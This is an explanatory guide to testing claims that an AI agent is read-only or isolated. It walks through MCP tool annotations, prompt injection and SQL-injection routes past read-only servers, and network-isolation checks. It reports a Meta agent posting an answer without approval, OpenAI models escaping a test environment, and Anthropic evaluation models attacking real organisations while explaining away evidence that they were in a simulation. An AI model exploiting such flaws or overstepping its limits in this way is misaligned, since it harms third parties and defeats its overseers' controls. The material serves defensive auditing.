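An agent's answer can cause harm when someone acts on it. In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The Information reported that the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee acted on it. *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (The Verge, 2026) reports that, for almost two hours, Meta employees could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that no user data was mishandled.

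Meta's spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response" and that the employee could have avoided the incident by making other checks. A human colleague could indeed have given the same bad advice. But if the employee's checks were the safeguard, a deployer who relies on them should list them as a control. (Posting to a forum is itself a change, so Meta's agent was not read-only in the strict sense. The forum post exposed no data, though, until somebody followed the advice in it.)

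Suppose the billing assistant misstates a balance and an employee credits the customer's account. Controls on the employee's action, such as a second approval for large credits, still apply, and the assistant should show the record behind its answer so that the employee can check it. If the assistant's output goes to another agent that can change accounts, the assistant can cause changes through that agent, so the deployer has to limit what that agent may do in response to the assistant's messages.

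### Using up money and capacity

Reading also costs money. Suppliers charge for text by the token, a unit that is often part of a word. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper. If the billing assistant fetched one average page for each of its 2,000 daily database queries, it would read

2,000 × 2,500 = 5 million tokens a day.

If a mistake or a malicious ticket sent the agent to research papers instead, it would read 250 million tokens, at 50 times the cost. Anthropic's fetcher has no default limit on the number of pages. A query that searches every customer record may also slow the billing system for everyone. The deployer therefore still needs caps on spending, on the number and length of pages fetched, and on how long a query may run.

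### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination behind these data leaks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data to the attacker. An attacker who puts a prompt injection in that content may be able to direct both the reading and the sending, even if the agent cannot write to a database.

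The billing assistant has all three, spread over several tools:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | Yes | Possibly, in text that customers supplied | No |
| Ticket search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Page fetcher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saved notes | If it saves account details | If it saves text from tickets or web pages | No |

A reviewer who approved these tools one at a time would find none with all three properties. The danger arises when the assistant can use the database and the page fetcher in the same session. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog makes the same point about an email search tool, whose risk depends on what else is in the session. An exclusion should therefore consider all the tools available in a session.

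Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval. Either of two abilities is enough to give an agent the last property, so an agent that cannot write still has it if it can send a web request. Removing the billing assistant's write access would therefore not make it comply with Meta's rule.

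Meta does allow an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The billing assistant could work this way, except that its notes carry content between sessions. If it saves account details on Monday and loads them on Tuesday, Tuesday's session contains private data before the assistant queries the database. A note copied from a malicious ticket brings in untrusted content the same way. Unless the deployer controls what the assistant may save, it should assume that every session that loads the notes has both properties.

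People disagree about whether an agent can safely have all three. Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one, usually the ability to send data out, because attackers will keep trying until they find something that gets past a filter. Newer models resist attacks far better, though. In tests of Anthropic's coding tool that Willison reported in August 2026, Trajectory Labs made 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models, and none succeeded.

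That is a strong result, and it makes a successful attack on an agent with similar protection much less likely, but it does not make the outbound filter inapplicable. If attacks succeeded once in 250 attempts on average, and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no success in 720 would still be about 6%. More importantly, the model's resistance is a compensating control, and the record should name the model and its settings so that somebody can test them.

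### Why removing write access is still worthwhile

Read-only access is still useful because an agent whose accounts cannot delete or alter records cannot destroy them directly, whether through an attack or its own mistake. If Yue's agent had only had permission to read her email, it could not have emptied her inbox. The billing assistant's deployer gets the same protection for its customer records and has fewer possible accidents to plan for.

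Withholding a permission also tends to be more dependable than relying on human approval. Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid testers that replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An employee approving the billing assistant's actions all day would probably do no better, so a database account that cannot write may protect the records more than an approval step would.

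The same reasoning applies to read access, which a "read-only" label does not limit. PromptArmor's main advice to companies that use Copilot Cowork is to cut back excessive permissions. A successful attack on the read-only billing assistant exposes one customer if the assistant can read only the account an employee is working on, but may expose 100,000 if it can read that many accounts.

### Verdicts for the billing assistant

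The three exclusions need different facts to be true, so the deployer has to judge them separately.

| Control to exclude | What would have to be true | Verdict | Better entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval before changes | The assistant cannot make a change that needs approval | May hold for the database, if its account cannot write | "Not applicable to the customer database. Saved notes assessed separately." |
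| Ability to undo changes | The assistant leaves nothing behind that staff might need to reverse | Fails because of the saved notes | "Applies to saved notes. Staff can delete them or restore an earlier copy." |
| Outbound data filtering | No data can leave the company through the assistant | Fails because of the page fetcher | "Applies. Not implemented; page fetcher switched off until the filter is in place." |

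The claim that the approval control does not apply has to be limited to the database, because the assistant also makes a change when it saves a note. Asking an employee to approve every note would be tedious, so the deployer may prefer to restrict what the assistant can save. If it does, the record should name that restriction as a compensating control.

The deployer could also change the assistant to fit the exclusions. If the assistant kept no notes and its database account could not write, there might be nothing left to undo. Removing the page fetcher would help justify excluding the outbound filter, but the deployer would still have to deal with images and links in the answers. Until then, the deployer should replace "read-only" in the record with a fuller description: the assistant can query customer accounts but not change them, saves notes between sessions, and sends requests to outside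 websites.

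## Testing the claim that an agent cannot change anything

The fuller description of the billing assistant includes the claim that it can query customer accounts but not change them, which somebody still has to check. Whether the claim is true depends on the enforcement point, the component that would stop a forbidden action. A deployer who says that an agent "can't write" may be relying on any of five things, two of which would not stop it from writing.

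### What could stop a write

A database query from the billing assistant starts as text that the model writes. A tool server, the program that offers the query tool, receives this text and sends it to the database under some login. The deployer can place a restriction at any of these stages. The table lists these restrictions from weakest to strongest.

| Restriction | How it is meant to prevent a write | What it leaves open |
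|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model reads "do not change anything" and complies | The model may misread the instruction, or follow a prompt injection instead |
| Tool annotation | The publisher labels the tool "read-only" | The label may be false, and nothing checks it |
| Filter on the text of a query | The tool server rejects queries that look like writes | Any harmful query that the filter's author did not foresee |
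| Read-only transaction | The tool server puts the database into a read-only state before each query | A query that ends this state first |
| Login without write rights | The database refuses writes from this login | Stored procedures that run with someone else's rights, shared connection settings, and everything outside the database |

The instruction and the annotation are not enforcement points at all, since no component refuses the write if they fail.

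A filter can refuse some queries, but only on the basis of their wording. ExecuteAutomation's database server had a read tool that accepted any query beginning with SELECT, the SQL keyword for a lookup. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes two ways past this check. A query could contain a second command after the first. A lookup could also run a stored procedure, a small program kept inside the database, that updated data. Some built-in functions also let a lookup cut off other users' sessions. The author of a filter has to anticipate every such case, because an attacker needs only one that was missed.

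A transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as a unit. In a read-only transaction, the database refuses to make changes, which is more reliable than a check outside the database because the database can determine what each command does. In this mode, PostgreSQL, a widely used database, blocks commands that insert, update or delete rows, except in temporary tables, and commands that create or remove tables. PostgreSQL's manual page *SET TRANSACTION* warns that the database may still write some data to disk. The bigger weakness is that an agent that can send commands can also send the one that ends the transaction.

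A query cannot normally change the rights of its login. As a shortcut, administrators sometimes give a login full rights and make its transactions read-only by default. Fuhr and Lane's *BEGIN WORK READ ONLY;* (2006), a thread on a PostgreSQL mailing list, points out that such a login can switch the default off and then do anything its rights allow. Fuhr considered withholding rights more secure but more work, since someone has to set them on every table, and considered read-only transactions convenient for preventing "oops" mistakes. It still makes sense to rely on withheld rights for security and to use read-only transactions to prevent accidental changes.

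A login without write rights may still be able to update a table by calling a stored procedure. Some procedures run with their owner's rights rather than those of the login that calls them.

### The readOnlyHint annotation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had tool annotations since March 2025. The most relevant here is readOnlyHint, which a tool's publisher sets to true or false. *Class ToolAnnotations*, in MCP's developer documentation, defines a read-only tool as one that has no side effects beyond using computing resources and does not create, update or delete data in any system. A publisher therefore cannot truthfully set readOnlyHint to true for the billing assistant's note-saving tool or for a query tool that keeps a history of searches.

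If a publisher leaves out readOnlyHint, the client (the application that contains the model) should assume that the tool can make changes. If the publisher also leaves out a second annotation, destructiveHint, the client should assume that those changes may be destructive. A missing label therefore does no harm if the client follows these defaults, but according to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, clients vary in how strictly they follow them.

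The word "hint" in the name comes from a dispute during the original review. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The reviewers compromised on a rule that is still in the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. The blog post explains that the rule is needed because a server can declare itself read-only and still delete a user's files. It recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

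If a publisher wrongly labels a tool read-only, the tool can change something before the user sees the action, because clients may skip the confirmation dialog for tools with that label. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm write actions by default, treats a tool without readOnlyHint as a write action, and respects the hint where it is present.

Other clients handle readOnlyHint differently. *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, a page in the documentation for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, says that the hint affects confirmation in an older mode that Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027. For the newer mode, the page warns developers not to assume that the hint bypasses approval, because annotations "describe behavior, not permission grants". Testing a tool in one client therefore does not show how another client will treat it.

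This makes the label a particularly bad reason for excluding human approval from the billing assistant. If the query tool is falsely labeled read-only, that one error may lead the deployer to drop approval from the list of controls and the client to drop the confirmation dialog.

A read-only label can support enforcement if the same company sets it and acts on it. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a policy that administrators can write to block every tool not marked as read-only, though the policy cannot control tools on anyone else's servers. Google Cloud counts its general query tool for BigQuery, a data warehouse, as a write tool because it can modify data, so the policy blocks agents from using it even for harmless lookups. By the same standard, the billing assistant's query tool is a write tool unless something else restricts it.

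### How often labels are missing or descriptions are wrong

Two studies counted annotations and reached very different figures. In the larger one, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their lists of tools, without running any tool. About half of the servers (4,838) returned at least one tool. They listed 98,291 tools in total, of which 26.0% had no annotation.

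In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 in the registry that users install on their own computers. Afsar tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying passwords. The 195 servers that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotation.

Most of the difference comes from a single publisher, which supplies 45.0% of the tools in the census by Trofimov and Novikov and annotates all of them. Among the other tools, 47.2% have no annotation.

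That leaves a gap of 11.6 percentage points. Servers that a publisher hosts may differ from those that users install. Chance may also contribute, because every server in Afsar's sample annotated either all of its tools or none, so the 2,766 tools reflect only 194 decisions by publishers (one server had no tools). The largest server has 300 tools, about 11% of the total, so that server alone could have moved the result by almost as much as the gap.

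The share of MCP tools without annotations varies by sample. Afsar found that 41.5% had none in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, while *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that 82.5% had none (1,531 of 1,856). A deployer can learn more from listing the few tools its own agent uses than from any general figure.

An annotation is also weak evidence that anyone considered whether the tool can change anything. In the census, 52.8% of all tools are annotated as read-only but also have a value for destructiveHint, which has no meaning for a read-only tool. Publishers may be copying a template. Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about intent, and they recorded the tools' annotations, not their behavior.

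*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what tools are described as doing with what their code does. The researchers collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, and had both a usable description and the underlying code for 17,030 of them. A program gathered the code that each tool runs, and a language model judged whether it matched the description. Because language models tend to agree with the way a question is put, the researchers asked the model once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, they used a third prompt to decide between them.

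This method flagged 1,907 mismatches, or 11.2% of the valid pairs, and 35% of the servers had at least one. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code could do, which is seldom dangerous. Undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data, sending data elsewhere or using excessive resources, made up 24.8% of the mismatches. The researchers give the example of a weather tool that also saves the city in a usage history and updates the user's profile, although a deployer reading its description would think it only looks up the weather.

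A quarter of 1,907 is about 470 tools, or 2.8% of those compared. The share that undermines a read-only claim could be smaller, since only some of these side effects change anything. It could also be larger, because the researchers counted each tool only under its main fault, and a tool whose description is entirely wrong may also write data.

The total is probably a slight underestimate. The researchers checked 200 flagged pairs by hand and found that 8 were false alarms. They also checked 200 pairs that the method had passed and found 5 real mismatches. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, then

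- 96% of the 1,907 flagged pairs are real mismatches, about 1,830;
- 2.5% of the 15,123 passed pairs are missed ones, about 380.

This gives roughly 2,210 mismatches, or 13% instead of 11.2%. The second figure is based on only five cases, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

None of these studies compared readOnlyHint with a tool's behaviour, so they don't measure how often the label is false. They do show that a deployer should check a publisher's account of a tool before relying on it.

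### Read-only modes that failed

Anthropic introduced MCP along with reference servers that showed developers how to use it. One let an agent query a PostgreSQL database in read-only mode. The server opened a read-only transaction, ran the agent's query and then cancelled the transaction.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes the flaw, an old one called SQL injection, in which text from outside runs as a database command. The server passed the agent's text to the database whole, even if it contained several commands. The first command could end the transaction, and the database would then run the rest with all the rights of the login. In Datadog's demonstration, a chatbot user presented the request as preparation for a migration, and the database deleted all its tables.

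The server came out on 19 November 2024, and a security researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog found it independently and reported it with a fix on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, applied the fix on 9 April. Anthropic fixed its source code and archived the project on 29 May, but the downloadable package still had the flaw. In August, Datadog Security Labs still counted 21,000 downloads of that package a week. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of companies at risk is unknown, but the package was clearly still in use.

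A careful deployer could have missed this server's flaw, because neither reading its documentation nor testing it with a few hundred ordinary questions would have revealed it. The server also came from the company that created the protocol, and it had a real enforcement point, not just a label.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar problem with its own PostgreSQL server, which relied on a filter. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), an advisory of 4 September, reports that the filter's list of forbidden inputs was incomplete. An attacker could change data that was supposed to be read-only by planting text in material that a legitimate user's agent would process.

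The second advisory, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), followed five days later and describes a more serious flaw. In the server's default read-only mode, planted text could cause operating system commands to run on the machine hosting the database. This was possible only where the deployer ran its own PostgreSQL and had given the database login either administrator rights or the specific right to run programs. Version 1.1.7 of the server fixes both flaws.

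The damage this flaw could do depended on the login's permissions. An attacker could use a "read-only" tool with an administrator's login to do far more than change a record. If the login could only read the billing tables, the same text would still have got past the filter, but the database would have refused it.

AWS gives the same remedy in both advisories. The tool server should have its own login with only the rights it needs, so that the database enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it". For read-only use, this means three rights:

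- to connect to the database;
- to use the schemas (named groups of tables) that the agent needs;
- to read the tables in them.

AWS also advises forcing read-only transactions for this login and keeping the filter as an additional safeguard. The login must not belong to an administrator, because administrators can bypass restrictions on individual rows and read stored credentials.

Datadog Security Labs also recommends a restricted login, but found one attack that such a login does not stop. The reference server reused its database connections, so a setting changed during one query still applied to the next. An attacker could set the time limit for queries so low that other users' queries failed. No customer record would change, but staff might be unable to look anything up. The repaired version accepts only one command at a time and discards the connection after each query.

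### Testing the billing assistant's access

The deployer can test its claim about the customer database in five steps:

1. List the tools of the running assistant and the credentials behind each one.
2. Read the rights that those credentials hold from the database itself.
3. Attempt writes in a copy of the database.
4. Inspect stored procedures and other side effects.
5. Compare the state of the copy before and after a run.

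The tester should use the assistant's production credentials to request the list of tools. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, a server may offer different tools depending on the request's authorisation, so a tester who uses a developer's credentials may miss a tool that the assistant has. The list can also change, so the tester should date it.

What the agent can change depends on the credentials the tool server presents to the database. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that a shared tool server uses its own credentials when acting for many callers. An employee who is not allowed to change a balance could therefore be asking questions through a login that can change it. The foundation advises keeping write paths separate from read paths. For the billing assistant, that would mean a login that no other program uses.

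For the second step, the tester should have the database list the rights that are in force, because a configuration file or an access request only records what somebody intended. A login may hold a right directly, through a group, through a grant to all users, or because it owns a table, so the tester has to check all four. For the billing assistant, the list should contain only the three rights that AWS recommends. If it includes the right to update a table, the claim is false and the tester doesn't need to continue.

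The attempts at writing belong in a copy, because a successful one would damage real accounts. The copy must have the same logins and rights as the original, which an ordinary backup of one database may not include. The tester should make the attempts at three levels:

- directly, with the assistant's login;
- through the tool server;
- through the whole assistant, by asking it to change something.

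The direct attempt is the most informative because only the database can block it. If the tester asks the assistant to change a balance and it declines, the test shows only that the model declined on that occasion, not that it was unable to make the change. OpenAI's *Define tools* recommends testing each tool with representative, invalid and unauthorised inputs, and the last two are easy to forget. The tester should also repeat each direct attempt with a login that has write rights, which should succeed. If it fails too, the command probably contains a mistake, and the first failure is not evidence that the database blocks changes.

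The tester next lists the stored procedures that the assistant's login may run and reads the code of any that run with their owner's rights. Suppose one of them returns a summary of a customer's account and also updates the date of last contact. The assistant would then change a customer record every time it used the procedure, even though its login has no write rights on any table. The deployer could withdraw the right to run the procedure or give the assistant a version that only reads. The tester also inspects the tool server's own code, since it may keep a history of queries somewhere else.

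The last step can catch changes that nobody thought to look for. The tester records the contents of every table, along with the logins, rights, settings and scheduled jobs, then puts a typical day's 2,000 queries through the assistant, records everything again and compares the two records. Nobody else should use the copy in the meantime. Comparing the copy before and after an idle day also helps, because databases do some maintenance on their own.

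Sometimes the deployer cannot do all this, for instance because a supplier runs the database and will not disclose the login's rights. The correct status is then "not tested", or "inherited control" if the supplier provides current evidence that covers this login. The deployer also cannot read the rights that outside websites give to visitors such as the page fetcher, and opening certain addresses can cancel a booking or confirm a subscription. This is another reason to limit the claim to the customer database.

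### What 300 attempts without a write can prove

Suppose the tester puts 300 representative queries through the assistant and none of them changes anything. Write *p* for the chance that a query causes a write. If queries are independent, the chance of seeing no write in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

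If the agent's true write rate were above 1% of queries, a clean result would have come up less than one time in twenty. The true rate may well be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from a rate just under 1%. At 2,000 queries a day, a 1% rate would mean 20 writes a day.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives nearly the same answer. This shortcut also shows how fast the number of attempts needed grows as the claim gets stronger.

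| Clean attempts | Upper bound per query | Writes still possible at 2,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 a day |
| 2,190,000 | 0.00014% | 1 a year |

To lower the bound to one write a year, the deployer would have to run three years' worth of queries without a write.

Afsar used the same calculation for the finding that every server annotated either all of its tools or none. With no exceptions among 194 servers, the upper bound on the share of exceptions is 1.53%, and Afsar did not conclude that there are none. This was wise, because an earlier run had found four among 214 servers (1.9%), and finding no exceptions in a few hundred cases doesn't rule out finding some in the next few hundred.

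The calculation also assumes that later queries resemble the ones in the test. This is reasonable for honest mistakes by employees or the model, provided the tester draws the queries from real use and does not just reword one question 300 times. The assumption fails for attackers, because they choose their input. Anthropic's reference server could have answered a million ordinary billing questions without a write, and the right malicious text would still have caused one on the first try. The write rate over ordinary queries therefore does not measure the risk from attackers, who can put a text that works in as many support tickets as they like.

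Having security testers attack the assistant is worthwhile because they may find a flaw. But if all 300 of their attempts fail, the 1% bound does not apply to the next attacker, who may know a method the testers did not try.

Checking the rights granted to the agent's login means the tester doesn't have to sample from an endless variety of queries. If the login has no right to update a table, and can't run a procedure that updates it on the login's behalf, the database refuses every update from that login, whoever wrote the query and however they worded it. The tester can therefore check a finite list. With 40 tables and four kinds of write (inserting, updating and deleting rows, and emptying the whole table), the tester can make all 160 direct attempts.

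Those attempts are still useful for catching the tester's own mistakes. A tester may have read the rights of the wrong login or overlooked a group that the login belongs to, and one successful write would expose the error. The argument also assumes that the database enforces access rights correctly. Databases have had security flaws, so this is not certain, but it is much safer than assuming that a model will always follow an instruction or that a filter will recognise every dangerous query.

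If the billing assistant passes, its deployer can exclude human approval for changes to the customer database, citing the login's rights as the reason and the 160 refused attempts as supporting evidence. The deployer can also record the 300 clean queries as evidence about accidents in ordinary use.

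## Testing the claim that a system is isolated or out of scope

Suppose the billing assistant's deployer has switched off the page fetcher and now gives a different reason for excluding the outbound filter: the assistant has no internet connection. This reason concerns the assistant's surroundings, not its tools or permissions. Deployers also exclude controls by claiming that a system holds no sensitive data, that it is only a test system, or that another party is responsible for the risk.

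A claim about an agent's surroundings can become false even if nobody changes the agent. For example, a network administrator may open a connection for another program on the same machine, or a customer may type a card number into a support ticket, and neither is likely to have read the statement of applicability.

### How the payment card industry tests "not applicable"

The payment card industry is probably stricter about such claims than anyone else. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to organisations that handle card data or could affect its security. According to the Council's *What is the role of compliance-accepting entities and assessors*, an assessor must confirm every "not applicable" answer by testing, and document the test, before the organisation can get a compliant result.

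An instruction to leave out a requirement does not replace testing whether it applies. If the bank or card company that receives the report tells the assessor to leave a requirement out, the assessor records it as "not tested". Cumberland and Holloway, in *The New Approach To Reporting*, accept this answer from a hosting company that wants an assessment of its data centre service alone, but not from an organisation that wants to hide requirements it has not met or gain time while it fixes them.

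The scope of PCI DSS includes the systems, people and processes that handle card data, any system with an unrestricted connection to them, and anything else that could affect the data's security. An organisation can reduce this scope by segmenting its network with barriers. Without adequate barriers, the whole network is in scope. A system behind a barrier is out of scope only if it could not affect the security of card data "even if that component was compromised".

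That condition suits agents well. A prompt injection in a support ticket may be enough to give an attacker some control of the billing assistant, so the deployer should ask what an attacker who controlled the assistant could reach rather than what it normally does.

A policy against something is not evidence that it is absent. A merchant that bans wireless technology and uses none must still search for unauthorised wireless access points. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that these are easy to attach to a network and hard to detect. Similarly, a deployer that excludes a control for an agent because a connection does not exist must still run the check that would reveal the connection.

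Organisations have to repeat these checks at set intervals.

| Check | Who must do it | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the scope | Most organisations | 12 months |
| Confirm the scope | Service providers | 6 months |
| Confirm the scope | Organisations that a bank or card company singles out for extra checks | 3 months |
| Attack the barriers between networks | Most organisations that rely on them | 12 months |
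| Attack the barriers between networks | Service providers that rely on them | 6 months |
| Attack the barriers between customers | Providers that host several customers on shared systems | 6 months |

The three-month rule and the rule for shared systems come from appendices to the standard, reproduced in WithPCI's *A3.2.1 PCI DSS scope is documented and confirmed for accuracy* and WithPCI's *A1.1.4 The effectiveness of logical separation controls used to separate customer environments*. Organisations must also confirm the scope after any significant change and retest network barriers after any change to them. PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) adds that service providers must test at least every six months, so two tests in a year are not enough if eight months separate them. These intervals may change,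 because the council began work on the next version of the standard in 2026, as PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1* announced.

PCI DSS protects card data, so a system that holds none and cannot affect any is out of scope. This leaves a gap for agents, because an agent on such a system may still be able to harm someone else.

### Anthropic's evaluations that were not offline

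Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can carry out cyberattacks. In one kind of exercise, the model has to break into a mock system and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs these exercises without the safeguards that normally block misuse, to measure what the model can do. This amounts to excluding a control on the grounds that the environment is isolated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the practice is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained.

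Some of the environments came from an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected without either company knowing. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Several models then gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records two days later, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access and found three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

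The review had missed some runs. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI agent's search for the first review because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose quickly. It then scanned about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four occurred in environments built by the same partner.

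The isolation claim had therefore been false in at least some environments for about six months before anyone noticed. A yearly test could have missed the whole period.

Reading a sample of records would probably not have revealed the intrusions either. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a reviewer had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

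1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

(The odds of finding an open connection may have been better, since a model could have had one without misusing it.) Testing the network would have been much easier, since one request from an affected machine to an outside website would have refuted the claim. Anthropic says it could have helped to validate all internet access paths before the evaluations, monitor them live, and review network logs more thoroughly.

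### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models behave in ways their developers don't intend. The models had been wrongly told that they were offline, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

By 31 August, Anthropic also blamed the models in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It said they seemed to interpret evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

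In experiments for the September assessment, researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points within its run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. A third had stopped by itself during the incident but carried on in most reruns.

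Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but its revised explanation means that a deployer cannot count on the model to notice that isolation has failed and behave accordingly. An auditor should also treat the first explanation of an incident as provisional, especially if it relies on the model's own account.

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now runs a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, or to use an unexpected internet connection, before they take effect. The classifier also ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal cyber evaluations to stronger isolation as well. It asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to

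- verify the isolation before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment;
- confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks elsewhere;
- monitor every run as it happens and stop any that goes outside its limits;
- phrase those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.

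The last item is easy to adopt in any agent's prompt. An instruction not to use the connection still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open, but telling the model that it does not exist may lead the model to misread everything it finds there.

In April, well before the discovery, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. People tend to leave test environments out of scope because nothing in them seems worth protecting.

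### Test systems and systems without sensitive data

Microsoft disclosed a similar case in January 2024. Attackers linked to the Russian state had guessed the password of an account in an old test system. The account did not require a second proof of identity (multi-factor authentication). From there, the attackers used an old test application with extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems and read the email of senior executives and other staff.

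The controls a system needs depend on what data it holds, what it can connect to, and which passwords it contains. The label "test system" describes only what the owner uses the system for.

The billing assistant's deployer may already have a risky test system: the copy of the customer database where a tester attempts writes. The copy has the same logins and rights as the original, and if someone made it from a backup, it also contains real accounts. If the passwords match, anyone who breaks into the copy may be able to log in to the real database. The deployer should therefore fill the copy with invented customers, give its logins new passwords, and block its connections to production systems. Until then, the copy needs the same protection as the original.

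A claim that a system holds no sensitive data has to be tested with a search, because such data turns up where nobody intended it. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests using software that looks for card numbers across the network, including in error logs and copies of a computer's memory. An organisation that receives card data through a channel not meant for it must either protect that channel under PCI DSS or securely delete the data and prevent more from arriving that way. Support tickets are one such channel, since a customer disputing a charge may well include the card number.

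Encryption rarely supports this claim. A storage company that holds encrypted card data and has no access to the keys may leave that data out of its scope. The billing assistant has to read account data in plain text to answer questions, so its deployer cannot use the same argument.

### Attempting connections from inside

To test whether the assistant can reach the internet, the tester has to try connecting from where its tools run, because a scan from outside shows only what can get in. If the database tool and the ticket search run on different machines, the tester has to try both, using the tools' own accounts.

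The attempts should include more than a web page. The tester can also try

- connecting to a numerical internet address, in case the block only covers names;
- looking up a website's name, since an attacker can hide data in the name itself;
- sending an email;
- downloading a software package;
- reaching other machines on the internal network, which may have internet access and pass data on.

It helps to aim these attempts at an outside server that the tester controls, because if the network blocks only the replies, an attempt looks like a failure from inside even though the data arrived. As with the attempted writes, the tester should repeat each attempt from a machine with internet access, where it ought to succeed. The PCI Security Standards Council notes that a penetration test (a simulated attack) that finds nothing usually points to shortcomings in the tester. The tester may be an employee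 but must be organisationally independent.

For most agents, the claim "no internet connection" is false as worded, because the model runs on its supplier's computers and the agent has to reach them. Anthropic's rules for partners permit a connection only to the model's own service. Anthropic also wants the keys for that service kept outside the environment. The deployer should make the narrower claim that the agent can connect only to its model supplier, then test that connections to all other destinations fail. Even this connection can leak files, since researchers have used Anthropic's own service to get files out of Claude Cowork. A relay that adds the deployer's key to each request, and rejects requests with any other key, would prevent uploads to an attacker's account.

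These attempts find open paths, like the one in Anthropic's evaluations, but they would not have found the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models exploited. Having a capable model attack the barrier may find such flaws, and is worth the effort for a model that is skilled at hacking and runs without safeguards. For a billing assistant, the deployer can reasonably start by checking for open paths.

### Tracing where the data goes

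An environment can pass every connection test and still leak data through a route that everyone regards as normal, such as a nightly backup that copies the assistant's logs to another company's storage.

To confirm its scope under PCI DSS, an organisation has to identify

- every flow of card data, and every place that stores, processes or transmits it, including backups and places outside the supposed boundary;
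- every system that connects to the protected environment or could affect its security;
- every barrier, with a justification for treating what lies beyond it as out of scope;
- every connection through which a third party has access.

The billing assistant's deployer can use the same list for customer accounts. The diagram should show the model supplier, which receives account data whenever the assistant answers a question about a customer.

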